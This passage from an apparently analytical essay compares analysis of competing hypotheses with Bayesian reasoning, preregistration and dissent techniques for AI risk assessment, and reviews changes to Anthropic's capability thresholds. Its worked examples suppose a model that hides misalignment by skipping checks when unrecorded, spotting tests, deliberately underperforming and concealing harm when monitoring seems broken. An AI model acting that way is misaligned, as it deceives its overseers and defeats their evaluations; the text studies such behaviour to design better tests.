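| Does well on hard programming tasks | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| **Items against** | **1** | **2** | **0** |

The clean sabotage result fits all three hypotheses. An aligned model wouldn't attempt sabotage, a weak one would attempt it and fail, and a hiding one would wait until it expected to get away with it. The team therefore deletes that row in the fourth step as not diagnostic. A thousand more runs of the same test would hardly help. The team needs a test that a hiding model would probably fail, such as one the model couldn't tell apart from real work.

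This fourth step is the most useful part of ACH for people who write AI risk assessments, because it keeps them from padding their assessments with results that every hypothesis predicts.

In the fifth step, the team counts the items of evidence against each hypothesis and prefers the hypothesis with the fewest, however much evidence supports the others. Here that is "hiding", which has no items against it. In the sixth step, the team asks whether the ranking depends on an item that might be wrong. It does in this case, because if a software bug caused the skipped checks, "aligned" and "hiding" would tie at zero. The team then reports how likely it considers each hypothesis, and finally lists future findings that would suggest it was mistaken.

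### What the count leaves out

Heuer's rule would lead the team to conclude that its model is most likely concealing a dangerous misalignment, largely because that hypothesis is so hard to contradict. A model that hides its aims will produce innocent-looking evidence, so an author who adds concealment to the matrix can expect few marks against it. The same rule could easily have favoured the belief that Iraq was hiding its weapons, since a search would also find nothing if the weapons were well hidden.

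Heuer built ACH on psychologists' findings about mistakes in thinking. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, objects that he misunderstood analysis by reducing it to psychology, when its purpose is to produce knowledge. The objection has some force here because an analyst who avoided every known bias could still combine the evidence incorrectly, as Heuer's count does.

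Bayes' rule is the correct way to combine the evidence. For each hypothesis, the team multiplies the prior probability by the probability of each item of evidence if that hypothesis were true. It then divides each result by the sum of all three, so that the probabilities add up to 100%. The figures below are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the items are independent given each hypothesis.

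| | Aligned | Weak | Hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prior probability** | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| No successful sabotage in tests | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Skips more checks when unrecorded | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Remarks that tasks look like tests | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Does well on hard programming tasks | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| **Probability after the evidence** | **74%** | **4%** | **22%** |

For "aligned", the product is 0.80 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 0.065. The products for "hiding" and "weak" are about 0.019 and 0.003. "Aligned" is therefore still more than three times as likely as "hiding", which ACH ranked first. But the probability of a hidden danger has risen from 5% to 22%, which isn't comforting. The clean sabotage result contributed nothing to this change, because its 0.9 appears in every column and cancels out.

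ACH gave a different answer partly because it does not use prior probabilities. If a second team started with 50% for "aligned", 20% for "weak" and 30% for "hiding", the same evidence would raise its probability for "hiding" to 72%. The two teams' ACH matrices would be identical, so they would not show the disagreement.

ACH's count also leaves out supporting evidence. The model's remarks about tests and its programming skill are both consistent with "aligned" but more likely under "hiding". Together they multiply the odds of "hiding" against "aligned" by 2.4, while the skipped checks, the only evidence ACH counts, multiply them by 2. In this example, leaving out the priors made "hiding" look too likely, and leaving out the support made the evidence for it look too weak. An analyst can't rely on such errors to cancel out.

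The last problem is that items of evidence may overlap. If the team had listed skipped checks in programming tasks and skipped checks in data tasks separately, "aligned" would have two items against it, even if a single habit caused both. An author can add items against any hypothesis by dividing the evidence more finely. Bayes' rule doesn't prevent this mistake either, and a team that wrongly multiplied by the same probabilities twice would raise "hiding" from 22% to 35%.

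In *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) compared analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with a step-by-step Bayesian procedure and found that neither improved accuracy or dealt with correlated evidence. According to Karvetski and Mandel, ACH users in that experiment tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent, and did so even more when the correlation was easier to see.

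### The trial of 50 British analysts

Dhami and colleagues tested ACH on 50 intelligence analysts who were in training at a UK intelligence organisation and had 14 months' experience on average. The researchers randomly chose half of them to take a half-day course in ACH before the task and gave that half written instructions to follow. The other half did the task however they liked and took the course afterwards.

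In the task, the analysts had to work out which of four tribes a man from Zuma, an invented region, belonged to. The Acanda made up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. Interrogators had given the man a truth serum, so the analysts could trust his answers. They knew whether he had each of 12 features and what share of each tribe had it. For example, he was under 40, as were 90% of the Conda and the Dengo but only 10% of the Acanda and the Bango.

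If the features are treated as independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule makes the man most likely a Conda (46%), followed by a Dengo (31%), a Bango (15%) and an Acanda (8%). Ignoring the sizes of the tribes would wrongly put the Acanda first, at 36% to the Conda's 33%. Heuer's count also fails to single out the Conda. If an analyst marks an answer as inconsistent with a tribe whenever fewer than half its members would give it, there are five marks each against the Acanda, the Bango and the Conda, and seven against the Dengo. The most likely tribe therefore ties with the least likely, and the second most likely comes last.

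| Result | Used ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Identified all 12 items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether the conclusion was sensitive to changes | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

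ACH made the analysts more thorough but not noticeably more accurate. About a third of each group chose the right tribe, compared with the quarter expected from random guessing. The trial was so small that its results are compatible with ACH lowering the success rate by about 24 percentage points or raising it by about 29. The difference in the use of base rates (here, the sizes of the tribes) is much harder to attribute to chance. About half the untrained analysts used them, compared with three of those who followed ACH, which never mentions them.

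The trial arguably didn't test ACH as Heuer designed it, since only five of the 25 trained analysts relied solely on contrary evidence. Another 19 also added up supporting evidence, which is closer to what Bayes' rule requires. But following Heuer's count faithfully would have produced a tie, so better discipline alone wouldn't have fixed the method. Organisations also depart from his design. The British handbook has analysts score how likely each item of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true, then add up the scores. Analysts are right to estimate these likelihoods, but they should multiply them instead of adding them.

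In a companion analysis published in 2018, Mandel and colleagues examined the probabilities that the same 50 people gave for each tribe. The four figures should add up to 100%, but the average total was 154% for the untrained analysts and 177% for the ACH users. The ACH users' figures were also less accurate, with an average error of 26 percentage points compared with 21, although both differences could be due to chance. ACH clearly helped its users recognise diagnostic evidence. Their ratings of how useful each feature was had a correlation of 0.68 with the features' true usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the untrained group. But they hadn't learned how to combine that evidence, and the ACH users who rated usefulness best weren't noticeably more accurate about the tribe.

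One fair objection is that real analysts seldom receive exact percentages, let alone a truth serum. Dhami and colleagues answer that ACH should work better on a tidy problem than on a messy one, which is plausible, but their trial didn't test it. Karvetski and Mandel therefore used vaguer evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates whether the suspect in each of six graffiti cases was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence included terms such as "likely" and reports from informants of varying reliability. Each participant had first said what probability those terms conveyed, so the researchers could compare each person's conclusions with that person's own interpretation of the evidence. ACH didn't improve coherence on any of several tests. Its users also treated evidence that should have favoured neither hypothesis as if it favoured one. The participants weren't analysts, and the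 experiment measured whether their judgments were consistent, since these cases had no correct answer to compare them with.

### Does ACH reduce bias?

Heuer mainly wanted to reduce confirmation bias, which accuracy on a puzzle about tribes doesn't measure directly. Cheikes and colleagues tested whether the method reduces it, using 24 employees of a research corporation, half of whom had worked in intelligence analysis. The participants read 60 items of evidence about the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa, whose cause has never been agreed. The possible explanations were that a crew member rammed the powder bags too hard, that static electricity caused a spark, and that the gun captain planted a bomb. The early evidence favoured the ramming and the bomb, and the later evidence counted against them.

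The participants seldom misjudged which hypothesis an item supported, but they gave more weight to items that supported what they already believed. Among those with no analysis experience, the correlation between current belief and the rating of new evidence was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. That is a large improvement, but it comes from only 12 people. Among the experienced participants, the correlation was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. ACH users also rated each item as they read it, while the others rated everything at the end, so the matrix may not fully explain the difference between the two groups.

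Cheikes and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, ACH helped analysts find the correct answer to one problem but not to another. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) presents these mixed results as a reason to use more structured methods.

Later researchers often found little bias to remove. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), Maegherman, Ask and colleagues taught some of 191 law students ACH and gave the rest general information about biases. The students then read about a criminal case with a main suspect and chose which questions to investigate. The researchers had expected the groups to differ, but both preferred questions that might clear the suspect. Only about a third of the students taught ACH said they had used the matrix.

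The layout of the matrix may be a weakness. Dhami led an experiment, published in 2024, in which 161 students and staff at a UK university saw the same evidence in one of three forms: Heuer's matrix with a column for each hypothesis, a matrix with a row for each hypothesis, or ordinary text. According to Product on Purpose's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)* (2026), a review from a project that catalogues thinking techniques, Heuer's layout did not reduce confirmation bias, but the one with hypotheses in rows did. In a second study, most of 62 Dutch military analysts showed no confirmation bias to begin with.

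The same review describes a 2025 experiment by Otzipka, a legal psychologist, in which 222 law students assessed an ambiguous homicide. Again the students showed no confirmation bias for ACH to reduce, but those who used it became more confident in their judgments of guilt. If filling in a matrix made a company's staff more confident in an AI risk assessment without making them more accurate, it would make their report more misleading.

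Unlike these experiments, *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) gave people a reason to want a particular answer, which makes it the closest available test of ACH on authors with a prior commitment. Otzipka and Volbert asked 159 people with training in legal psychology to act as expert witnesses and judge whether an allegation of child sexual abuse was credible. Each participant read a letter from the party that had supposedly hired them (the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court), and everyone then read the same ambiguous case file. About half used ACH, while the others followed normal German practice, which already requires experts to consider alternative explanations.

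The researchers scored the evidence that each participant found most compelling, from −1 if all of it favoured the defence to +1 if all favoured the alleged victim's side. Everyone leaned towards the defence, as German practice encourages, but people hired by the defence leaned 0.19 points further than those hired by the other side. ACH did not significantly reduce this gap, which was 0.14 points without ACH and 0.23 with it, though the increase may well be chance. The participants' overall ratings of credibility did not differ significantly by which side hired them or by whether they used ACH.

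The effect of the employer in this trial only just reached statistical significance, and a letter creates a much weaker commitment than a career or a shareholding. Comparing ACH with no method might have shown more benefit. But Otzipka and Volbert had publicly registered a prediction that ACH would reduce the bias, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

Mandel co-wrote several of the studies that count against ACH, and his long record of criticising the method is a prior commitment of his own, so independent results matter. Cheikes, Maegherman, Otzipka and their colleagues worked separately from him and also found little or no benefit, apart from the improvement among inexperienced people in the MITRE study. Nobody has yet tested ACH on an AI risk assessment, and most of the trials were too small to exclude a modest effect. Until someone finds a benefit, readers shouldn't treat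 an assessment as less biased because it used ACH.

### A record that other people can inspect

ACH is easier to defend for its transparency than for its record against bias. Houck, in *Thinking in Columns, Not Tunnels*, recommends it to forensic scientists and says that structured techniques make reasoning explicit, transparent and open to challenge. On this view, a matrix is worth having even if it doesn't improve the judgment of the person who fills it in, because someone else can find the mistake.

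Dhami and colleagues doubt this, because nine of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion that didn't match their own final matrix. Readers therefore can't safely assume that the matrix produced the conclusion. But the researchers could find those mismatches only because the analysts had written down their working. They could make the comparison for all 25 ACH users but for only 16 of the 25 untrained analysts. This modestly supports the defenders, provided that someone checks the record.

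AI risk assessors could list the rival hypotheses and the evidence as Heuer did, but estimate probabilities instead of marking evidence "consistent" or "inconsistent" and counting the marks. They would state their priors and combine the figures by Bayes' rule. Training may help them do this. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015), 43 analysts gave more coherent probabilities after brief instruction in organising such problems, but Mandel tested them immediately afterwards, so the improvement may not have lasted. The Bayesian procedure that Karvetski and colleagues tested failed, which is a reason not to expect too much. In that experiment, statistically correcting and averaging people's probabilities improved accuracy far more than either procedure did.

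A key assumptions check would catch some of what the table omits. The team in the example assumed that it would have noticed a dangerous model that wasn't hiding. It also assumed that the programming score was a fair measure of ability, although a hiding model might deliberately do badly. The second assumption did no harm because the model scored well. If the score had been poor, the team might have mistaken a hiding model for a weak one.

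Writing down probabilities also lets people see where they disagree. Suppose a colleague thinks an aligned model is 50% likely, not 30%, to skip more checks when unrecorded, perhaps because it could reasonably save time by skipping checks nobody needed. Changing that one figure lowers the probability of "hiding" from 22% to 15%. The colleagues now know they disagree about how aligned models treat routine checks, which they can investigate. But they can't tell from a table whether the colleague held that view before the result came in or adopted it afterwards to explain the result away.

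## Deciding in advance what would count as evidence

They could tell if the colleague had written the figure down before anyone ran the test. The same applies to the question, the method and the conclusion that each possible result would support. An author who fixes all of these in advance still has the same motives, but can no longer act on them by choosing which analysis to report, when to stop testing or how to interpret an unwelcome result.

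The author still chooses the test, so a developer that hopes for good news can commit in advance to an easy one. But outsiders can then object to the test before the result is known, when neither side can tell which objections will help it.

### Preregistration, registered reports and blind analysis

One way scientists decide in advance what would count as evidence is preregistration, in which a researcher files a dated public plan that names the hypothesis, the main outcome and the analysis. Nobody has to approve the plan, but anyone can later compare it with the published paper. Otzipka and Volbert preregistered their test of ACH on expert witnesses, so readers know they expected ACH to work.

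In a registered report, reviewers assess the study's plan before the data exist, and the journal agrees at that stage to publish the study whatever the results. This removes much of the reward for finding something exciting, because the same journal will also publish a dull result.

Blind analysis suits data that already exist. The analysts work on altered data until their method is final, and only then see the real result. Suppose a safety team wants to know whether a new model skips more safety checks than the old one. A colleague labels the two sets of records A and B at random and keeps the key. The team fixes bugs, settles borderline cases and decides which records to exclude without knowing which answer each choice favours. It can't recheck only the alarming results, because it doesn't know which ones they are. If the analysts might recognise a model by its style, the colleague can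 add a secret number to the counts and subtract it at the end.

In a 2015 article in *Nature*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter urged other sciences to adopt blind analysis. Physicists had noticed that new measurements of physical constants fell closer to previously published values than their margins of error would predict, which suggested that people kept looking for mistakes until they got the expected number. Particle physicists and cosmologists took up blinding in response. This is a good reason to try the method, but the evidence is one field's experience, not a trial comparing blinded teams with unblinded ones.

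### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart disease drugs and supplements, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none had been registered before publication, and 17 (57%) found that the treatment helped on the main outcome. All 25 published from 2000 onwards had been registered, and only two (8%) found a benefit.

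Kaplan and Irvin also found evidence of how registration could have caused the drop. Seven of the 30 older papers didn't specify a main outcome. Twelve of the 25 later trials had a significant positive result on a heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported almost half of the later trials as successes.

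But every early trial was unregistered and every later one was registered, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out a few other explanations. For example, the share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed (60% and 64%). They also mention the argument that fewer effective heart drugs were in development, which is harder to dismiss. Better routine care may also have left new treatments less room to help.

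The outcomes being measured also changed. By a count of the trials they list, 16 of the 30 older ones measured outcomes such as blood pressure or artery width, which are easier to improve than survival, compared with only 4 of the 25 later ones. This explains at most part of the drop, because among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. The timing also weakens the case for registration as the cause. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before the US register opened in 2000, so registering can't have shaped their original design. It could still have stopped researchers from switching outcomes when they wrote up the results.

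Even for very large trials, 8% is low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 very large trials and found that 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Something besides registration probably lowered the rate of favourable results in the later heart trials.

### Psychology papers that almost never fail

In psychology, *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 ordinary papers with 71 registered reports from about the same period. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

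The 96% is suspicious on its own. Suppose a typical study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists. Even if every hypothesis that psychologists tested were true, only 80% of the studies would come out positive. If half the hypotheses were true, and 5% of the tests of false ones came out positive by chance, the figure would be 42.5%. Either psychologists run far more sensitive studies than that, or many of their negative results are never published. Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports reduce both the selective publication of positive results and the number of false positives.

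Papers were not assigned to the two formats at random, though. Researchers may choose a registered report when they doubt a hypothesis or want to recheck someone else's surprising finding, and such studies would fail to support their hypotheses more often in any format. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, set out to compare registered reports with closely matched ordinary papers because there was still relatively little evidence that the format reduces bias.

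Both comparisons also count positive results rather than measure accuracy, and a rule that made researchers timid would lower that count too. In AI safety testing, developers often hope for a null result, such as "no dangerous behaviour found". If advance commitment works there as it seems to in medicine, developers who adopt it should report alarming results more often.

### How Anthropic's thresholds changed

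AI developers already make one kind of advance commitment by setting capability thresholds in their safety policies. These are levels of ability at which a model requires stronger protections. A threshold resembles a preregistered hypothesis, except that the developer writes it, runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite it at any time.

Anthropic's policy has become less specific about tests since 2023. The first version relied on evaluations specified in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests might miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and its best tests kept changing. It also admitted that it had finished one round of testing three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said that short deadlines led to rushed tests, which is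 plausible, but a team that had just missed a deadline would also be inclined to believe it.

The most important changes concern AI that speeds up AI research. The March 2025 policy had two thresholds for this, which Williams and Freund quote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI. In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced them with a single threshold, which the company reworded in April and July.

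| Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Lower level: a model that can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Higher level: one that can cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
| February 2026 | A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| April 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress at double the rate expected without much help from AI, plausibly because of automation |
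| July 2026 | As in April, except that progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much |

Anthropic (2026) described the April change as clarifying, for readers who were unsure, that "doubling" referred to AI progress and not to researchers' productivity. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the example that if a normal year multiplied the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at double the rate would multiply it by 81.

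The July change was more substantial. Suppose AI progress never exceeded 10 points a year before AI began to help, on some agreed scale. Easy ideas have since run out, so people alone would now manage 6 points, but AI tools raise the rate to 12. Under the April wording this could cross the threshold, since 12 is double 6. Under the July wording progress would have to reach 20, double the earlier maximum of 10. In its changelog, Anthropic explains that if progress is steady overall, there may be good reason to expect it to stay steady, and that the threshold is meant to detect the start of a dramatic feedback loop. The argument is reasonable, but in the example AI is responsible for half of all progress, and a company might want to take precautions before AI's share grew that large, even if the overall pace looked familiar.

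The company also rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. The February version covered AI that could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make weapons whose damage could go "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The new version covers AI that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" now needed to develop such weapons. To meet it, a model would have to let a well-resourced team do what otherwise requires one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The company said the change was meant to track the threat of concern more closely. The threshold now includes weapons comparable to COVID-19 in damage, but it requires the model to contribute more. A model that greatly helps a team without replacing the specialist could therefore fall below the new threshold even if it met the old one.

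### Learning or moving the goalposts?

The timing makes these revisions look bad. In early February 2026, Anthropic said that it was becoming harder to rule out the entry-level researcher threshold with confidence, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, it had dropped the threshold and its commitment to make a formal safety case if a model crossed it. The July wording took effect on July 8, a week before the cut-off date for the August report, which found that the models had not met the revised threshold. According to SiliconANGLE, the company said it was less confident in that finding than before. Each change to the research threshold since February has made it harder to cross or left it about the same.

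There is also a good case that the revisions reflect learning. Anthropic published its reasons and marked-up copies of most revisions, and a vague threshold is of little use. It had already promised sabotage risk reports for its strongest models whether or not they crossed the entry-level threshold, and it kept that promise. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so could require very expensive protections or even a pause. A company may be more honest about whether a model has crossed a threshold if the consequences are less burdensome.

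Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A company that had rewritten the threshold purely to avoid crossing it would be unlikely to announce four months later that it had crossed it. But the announcement is weaker evidence of candour than it looks, because it had milder consequences for the company than it would have had under the old policy, and because securities law penalises companies for omitting risks. METR had also just said publicly, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that it was plausible the July models had crossed an early warning threshold.

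The November announcement makes learning the better explanation for the change to the research threshold, but it doesn't cover the weapons threshold. The weapons change is more worrying because a model could now give a team significant help without crossing the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the new research wording but worries that the weapons wording ignores other routes to a weapon. He expects that if a leading developer's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find a way around it. He also expects developers to take precautions with a model that is obviously dangerous but technically doesn't cross a threshold. If he is right, developers mostly rely on their own judgment, and the thresholds constrain them very little.

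Scientists who depart from a preregistered plan are supposed to say so and report the planned analysis as well. Each time a developer changes the wording of its criteria, it could likewise give its verdict under both the old and new wording in at least one later report. It could also agree not to apply a revision to any model whose testing has begun. Under either rule, the company could still learn, and readers could see whether a change in wording had changed the verdict.

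### Thresholds without a stated tolerance

A change to a threshold is easier to judge if the developer has said how much risk it will accept. Safety engineers call this a risk tolerance and express it as a probability and a severity, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. A developer that had published such a figure could change a threshold and show that its tolerance hadn't changed. Without one, nobody can tell whether a new threshold reflects better knowledge of the danger or a greater willingness to accept it.

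Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining risk tolerances, and many used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without giving them a measurable meaning. Stelling and colleagues also found that some developers had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why.

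The researchers work at SaferAI, which wants companies to adopt this style of risk management, and they chose a demanding standard. They also graded written policies, not practices, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. But an outsider who wants to hold a developer to its commitments has only the written policy to rely on.

### What would lower a high estimate?

People who warn of catastrophe should face the same test. A warning is easier to trust if its author names something we could observe before any catastrophe and says how far the estimate would fall if we observed it. Some warnings are hard to put in this form. MIRI's warning is about what would happen if someone built smarter-than-human AI, so good behaviour by today's weaker models may hardly affect it. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is more open to evidence, because one of his reasons for concern is that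 Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence. This suggests a good plan would lower his estimate. Readers would still need to know what he would count as a good plan and whether it would bring the estimate down to 8% or 1%.

Some worried researchers have committed to forecasts on narrower questions. In 2022, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published odds on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky, who expected more abrupt progress, gave at least 16%, and Christiano gave 8%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, which favoured Yudkowsky by about two to one. If every AI had failed, the result would have favoured Christiano by only 1.1 to one (0.92 divided by 0.84).

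The bet put both men's reputations at real risk, but it was about how abruptly AI would improve. With its dated scenarios, the AI Futures Project likewise mostly risks being wrong about timing. Someone who correctly predicts the speed of AI progress can still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone. Sceptics should also say in advance what would change their minds. Newport, for example, could say which behaviour by an AI agent would persuade him that the warnings were partly right.

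### A worked example

The safety team in the ACH example arrived at a 22% probability that its model was hiding a dangerous misalignment. It now plans a test that could change that figure. The team will copy 300 tasks from real work and make the monitoring appear to have broken down in each. It will then count the tasks in which the model does something harmful and conceals it. If the model's written reasoning mentions in more than 15 tasks that it might be in a test, the result is void. A colleague who hasn't seen the count of harmful actions will decide whether the reasoning passed that limit.

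In an example with invented figures, an outside critic starts with a 60% probability that the model is hiding something. Before the test, the team and the critic agree how likely each result would be if the model were hiding something and if it weren't. They then publish the probability that each of them will report for every possible result.

| Result | Chance if hiding | Chance if not hiding | Team will report | Critic will report |
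|---|---|---|---|---|
| Void | 30% | 20% | 30% | 69% |
| No concealed harm | 30% | 72% | 11% | 38% |
| One or two cases | 15% | 6% | 41% | 79% |
| Three or more cases | 25% | 2% | 78% | 95% |

The last two columns come from Bayes' rule. For a clean result, the team multiplies 0.22 by 0.30 to get 0.066, and 0.78 by 0.72 to get 0.562. It then divides 0.066 by the sum of the two, which gives 11%.

The critic has agreed to fall from 60% to 38% after a clean result, and so can't dismiss it later as clever concealment. The table already allows for concealment, by giving a hiding model a 30% chance of passing. A team that had found concealed harm would still gain by declaring the test void, since 30% looks better than 41% or 78%, which is why the decision belongs to a colleague who hasn't seen the count. But a void result doesn't leave the team where it started, because it raises the figure from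 22% to 30%. (A model with something to hide is more likely to be looking out for tests.)

The commitment is also useful before anyone runs the test. Suppose the team will release the model only if the probability of "hiding" is below 5%. No result in the table would bring it that low, so the team knows that a single clean test can't justify a release. A second clean round, if it were independent of the first, would bring the probability to just under 5%.

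The team could still cheat by choosing chances that are nearly equal in both columns, so that no result would change its estimate much. But it would have to publish those chances, and anyone could then ask why it was running the test at all. The team may also learn something the table doesn't cover, such as that the model saw some of the tasks during training. It should then change its estimate and publish the new figure next to the one it had promised.

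## Assigned dissent, red teams and paid critics

A colleague who doubted the test might have asked beforehand whether the model had already seen the tasks. Committing in advance stops authors from explaining a result away, but it doesn't help them think of objections. For that, an author can argue against her own conclusion, ask a colleague to play devil's advocate, bring in people who truly disagree, or pay outsiders to find fault. Experiments suggest that sincere opponents improve people's thinking more than devil's advocates do. But when the US government recruited sincere opponents to challenge an intelligence estimate in 1976, their report turned out to be mostly wrong.

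### Arguing against yourself

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested ways to reduce the bias seen in the death penalty experiment five years earlier. They ran two experiments with 150 students, one on mixed evidence about a social issue and one on judging a person's personality. They told some students to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than trying to be fair did, perhaps because it gives people something definite to do. A safety team looking for a bug after a model fails a test could ask whether it would have looked for one if the model had passed.

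The technique has also worked on experts. People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just heard, which psychologists call anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts were less affected by such a number if they first listed arguments against it. A company's previous risk rating could act as an anchor. But Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, could not reproduce an earlier finding that students became less overconfident about an exam after listing reasons they might do badly.

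The premortem, devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, is a version for groups. The members imagine that their plan has already failed, and each writes down why. An AI company's team could imagine that a model it rated "very low" risk had sabotaged its research. A campaign group could imagine that the world had reached 2040 safely and ask what the group had got wrong.

Collins's *The premortem* describes a 2010 trial by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins in which 178 university students assessed a flu outbreak plan using one of five methods. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its drawbacks did. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. The trial measured how confident the students felt, so it can't show whether their doubts or their renewed confidence were justified.

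Collins also quotes a popular claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. The 1989 research behind that figure mainly counted and classified the reasons people gave, and people who list more reasons haven't necessarily found the right ones.

Premortems may also direct attention to the wrong causes. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, found that they reduced overconfidence but made people more likely to blame imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. A premortem at an AI company might likewise list hackers and reckless rivals but omit the possibility that the company's own tests were too easy. The organiser could require each person to name at least one cause that the team controls.

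### Pretended and sincere dissent

In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments on devil's advocacy. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who weren't. A related technique, dialectical inquiry, presents a complete rival plan built on opposite assumptions. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that past research found both techniques better for groups than an expert-based approach without conflict. That approach is easy to improve on, because a group that only receives an expert's advice hears no criticism.

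The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether it matters if a critic is sincere. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each learned that two other people shared their preference for a low award, while a third either agreed or argued for a high one. Some participants believed the dissenter was sincere, and others knew the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were identical and scripted, so only the apparent sincerity differed. The devil's advocate seemed mainly to prompt people to think of more reasons for their original view.

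Participants in that experiment didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore added versions where they knew, and counted and rated the solutions people proposed. The sincere dissenter did better than every kind of devil's advocate, including one whose real opinion matched the assigned role. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a sincere dissenter stimulates other people's thinking, and that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that a dissenter helps even when wrong, by breaking the majority's unanimity.

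These findings are compatible with Schwenk's. A devil's advocate seems better than no opposition, and a sincere opponent better still. But Nemeth measured thoughts and proposals, not the accuracy of risk estimates. Sincere disagreement can also go wrong. De Dreu and Weingart cite evidence that teams decide better when their members start with different preferences, but warn that the benefit disappears quickly as conflict intensifies.

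### Team B

In the mid-1970s, a board of outside advisers to the US president believed that the intelligence agencies were underestimating Soviet nuclear forces, and proposed giving outsiders the same secret data to produce a rival assessment. The director of central intelligence, William Colby, resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. The board and Bush's office set up three groups. Two studied missile accuracy and air defences. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes and now usually called Team B, studied Soviet objectives. Paul Wolfowitz, later deputy secretary of defence, attended its first meeting, according to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976).

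According to the report's introduction, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), the team had to decide "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates implied. Capable people can make a good case for many false claims. The team was also not asked to consider whether the estimates overstated Soviet aims, and the organisers chose members who already took a harder view of the Soviet Union. Team B concluded that Moscow was seeking world domination and might achieve military superiority within ten years.

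In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Garthoff compared the report with what became known later and found that virtually all of its criticisms of the official estimate were wrong.

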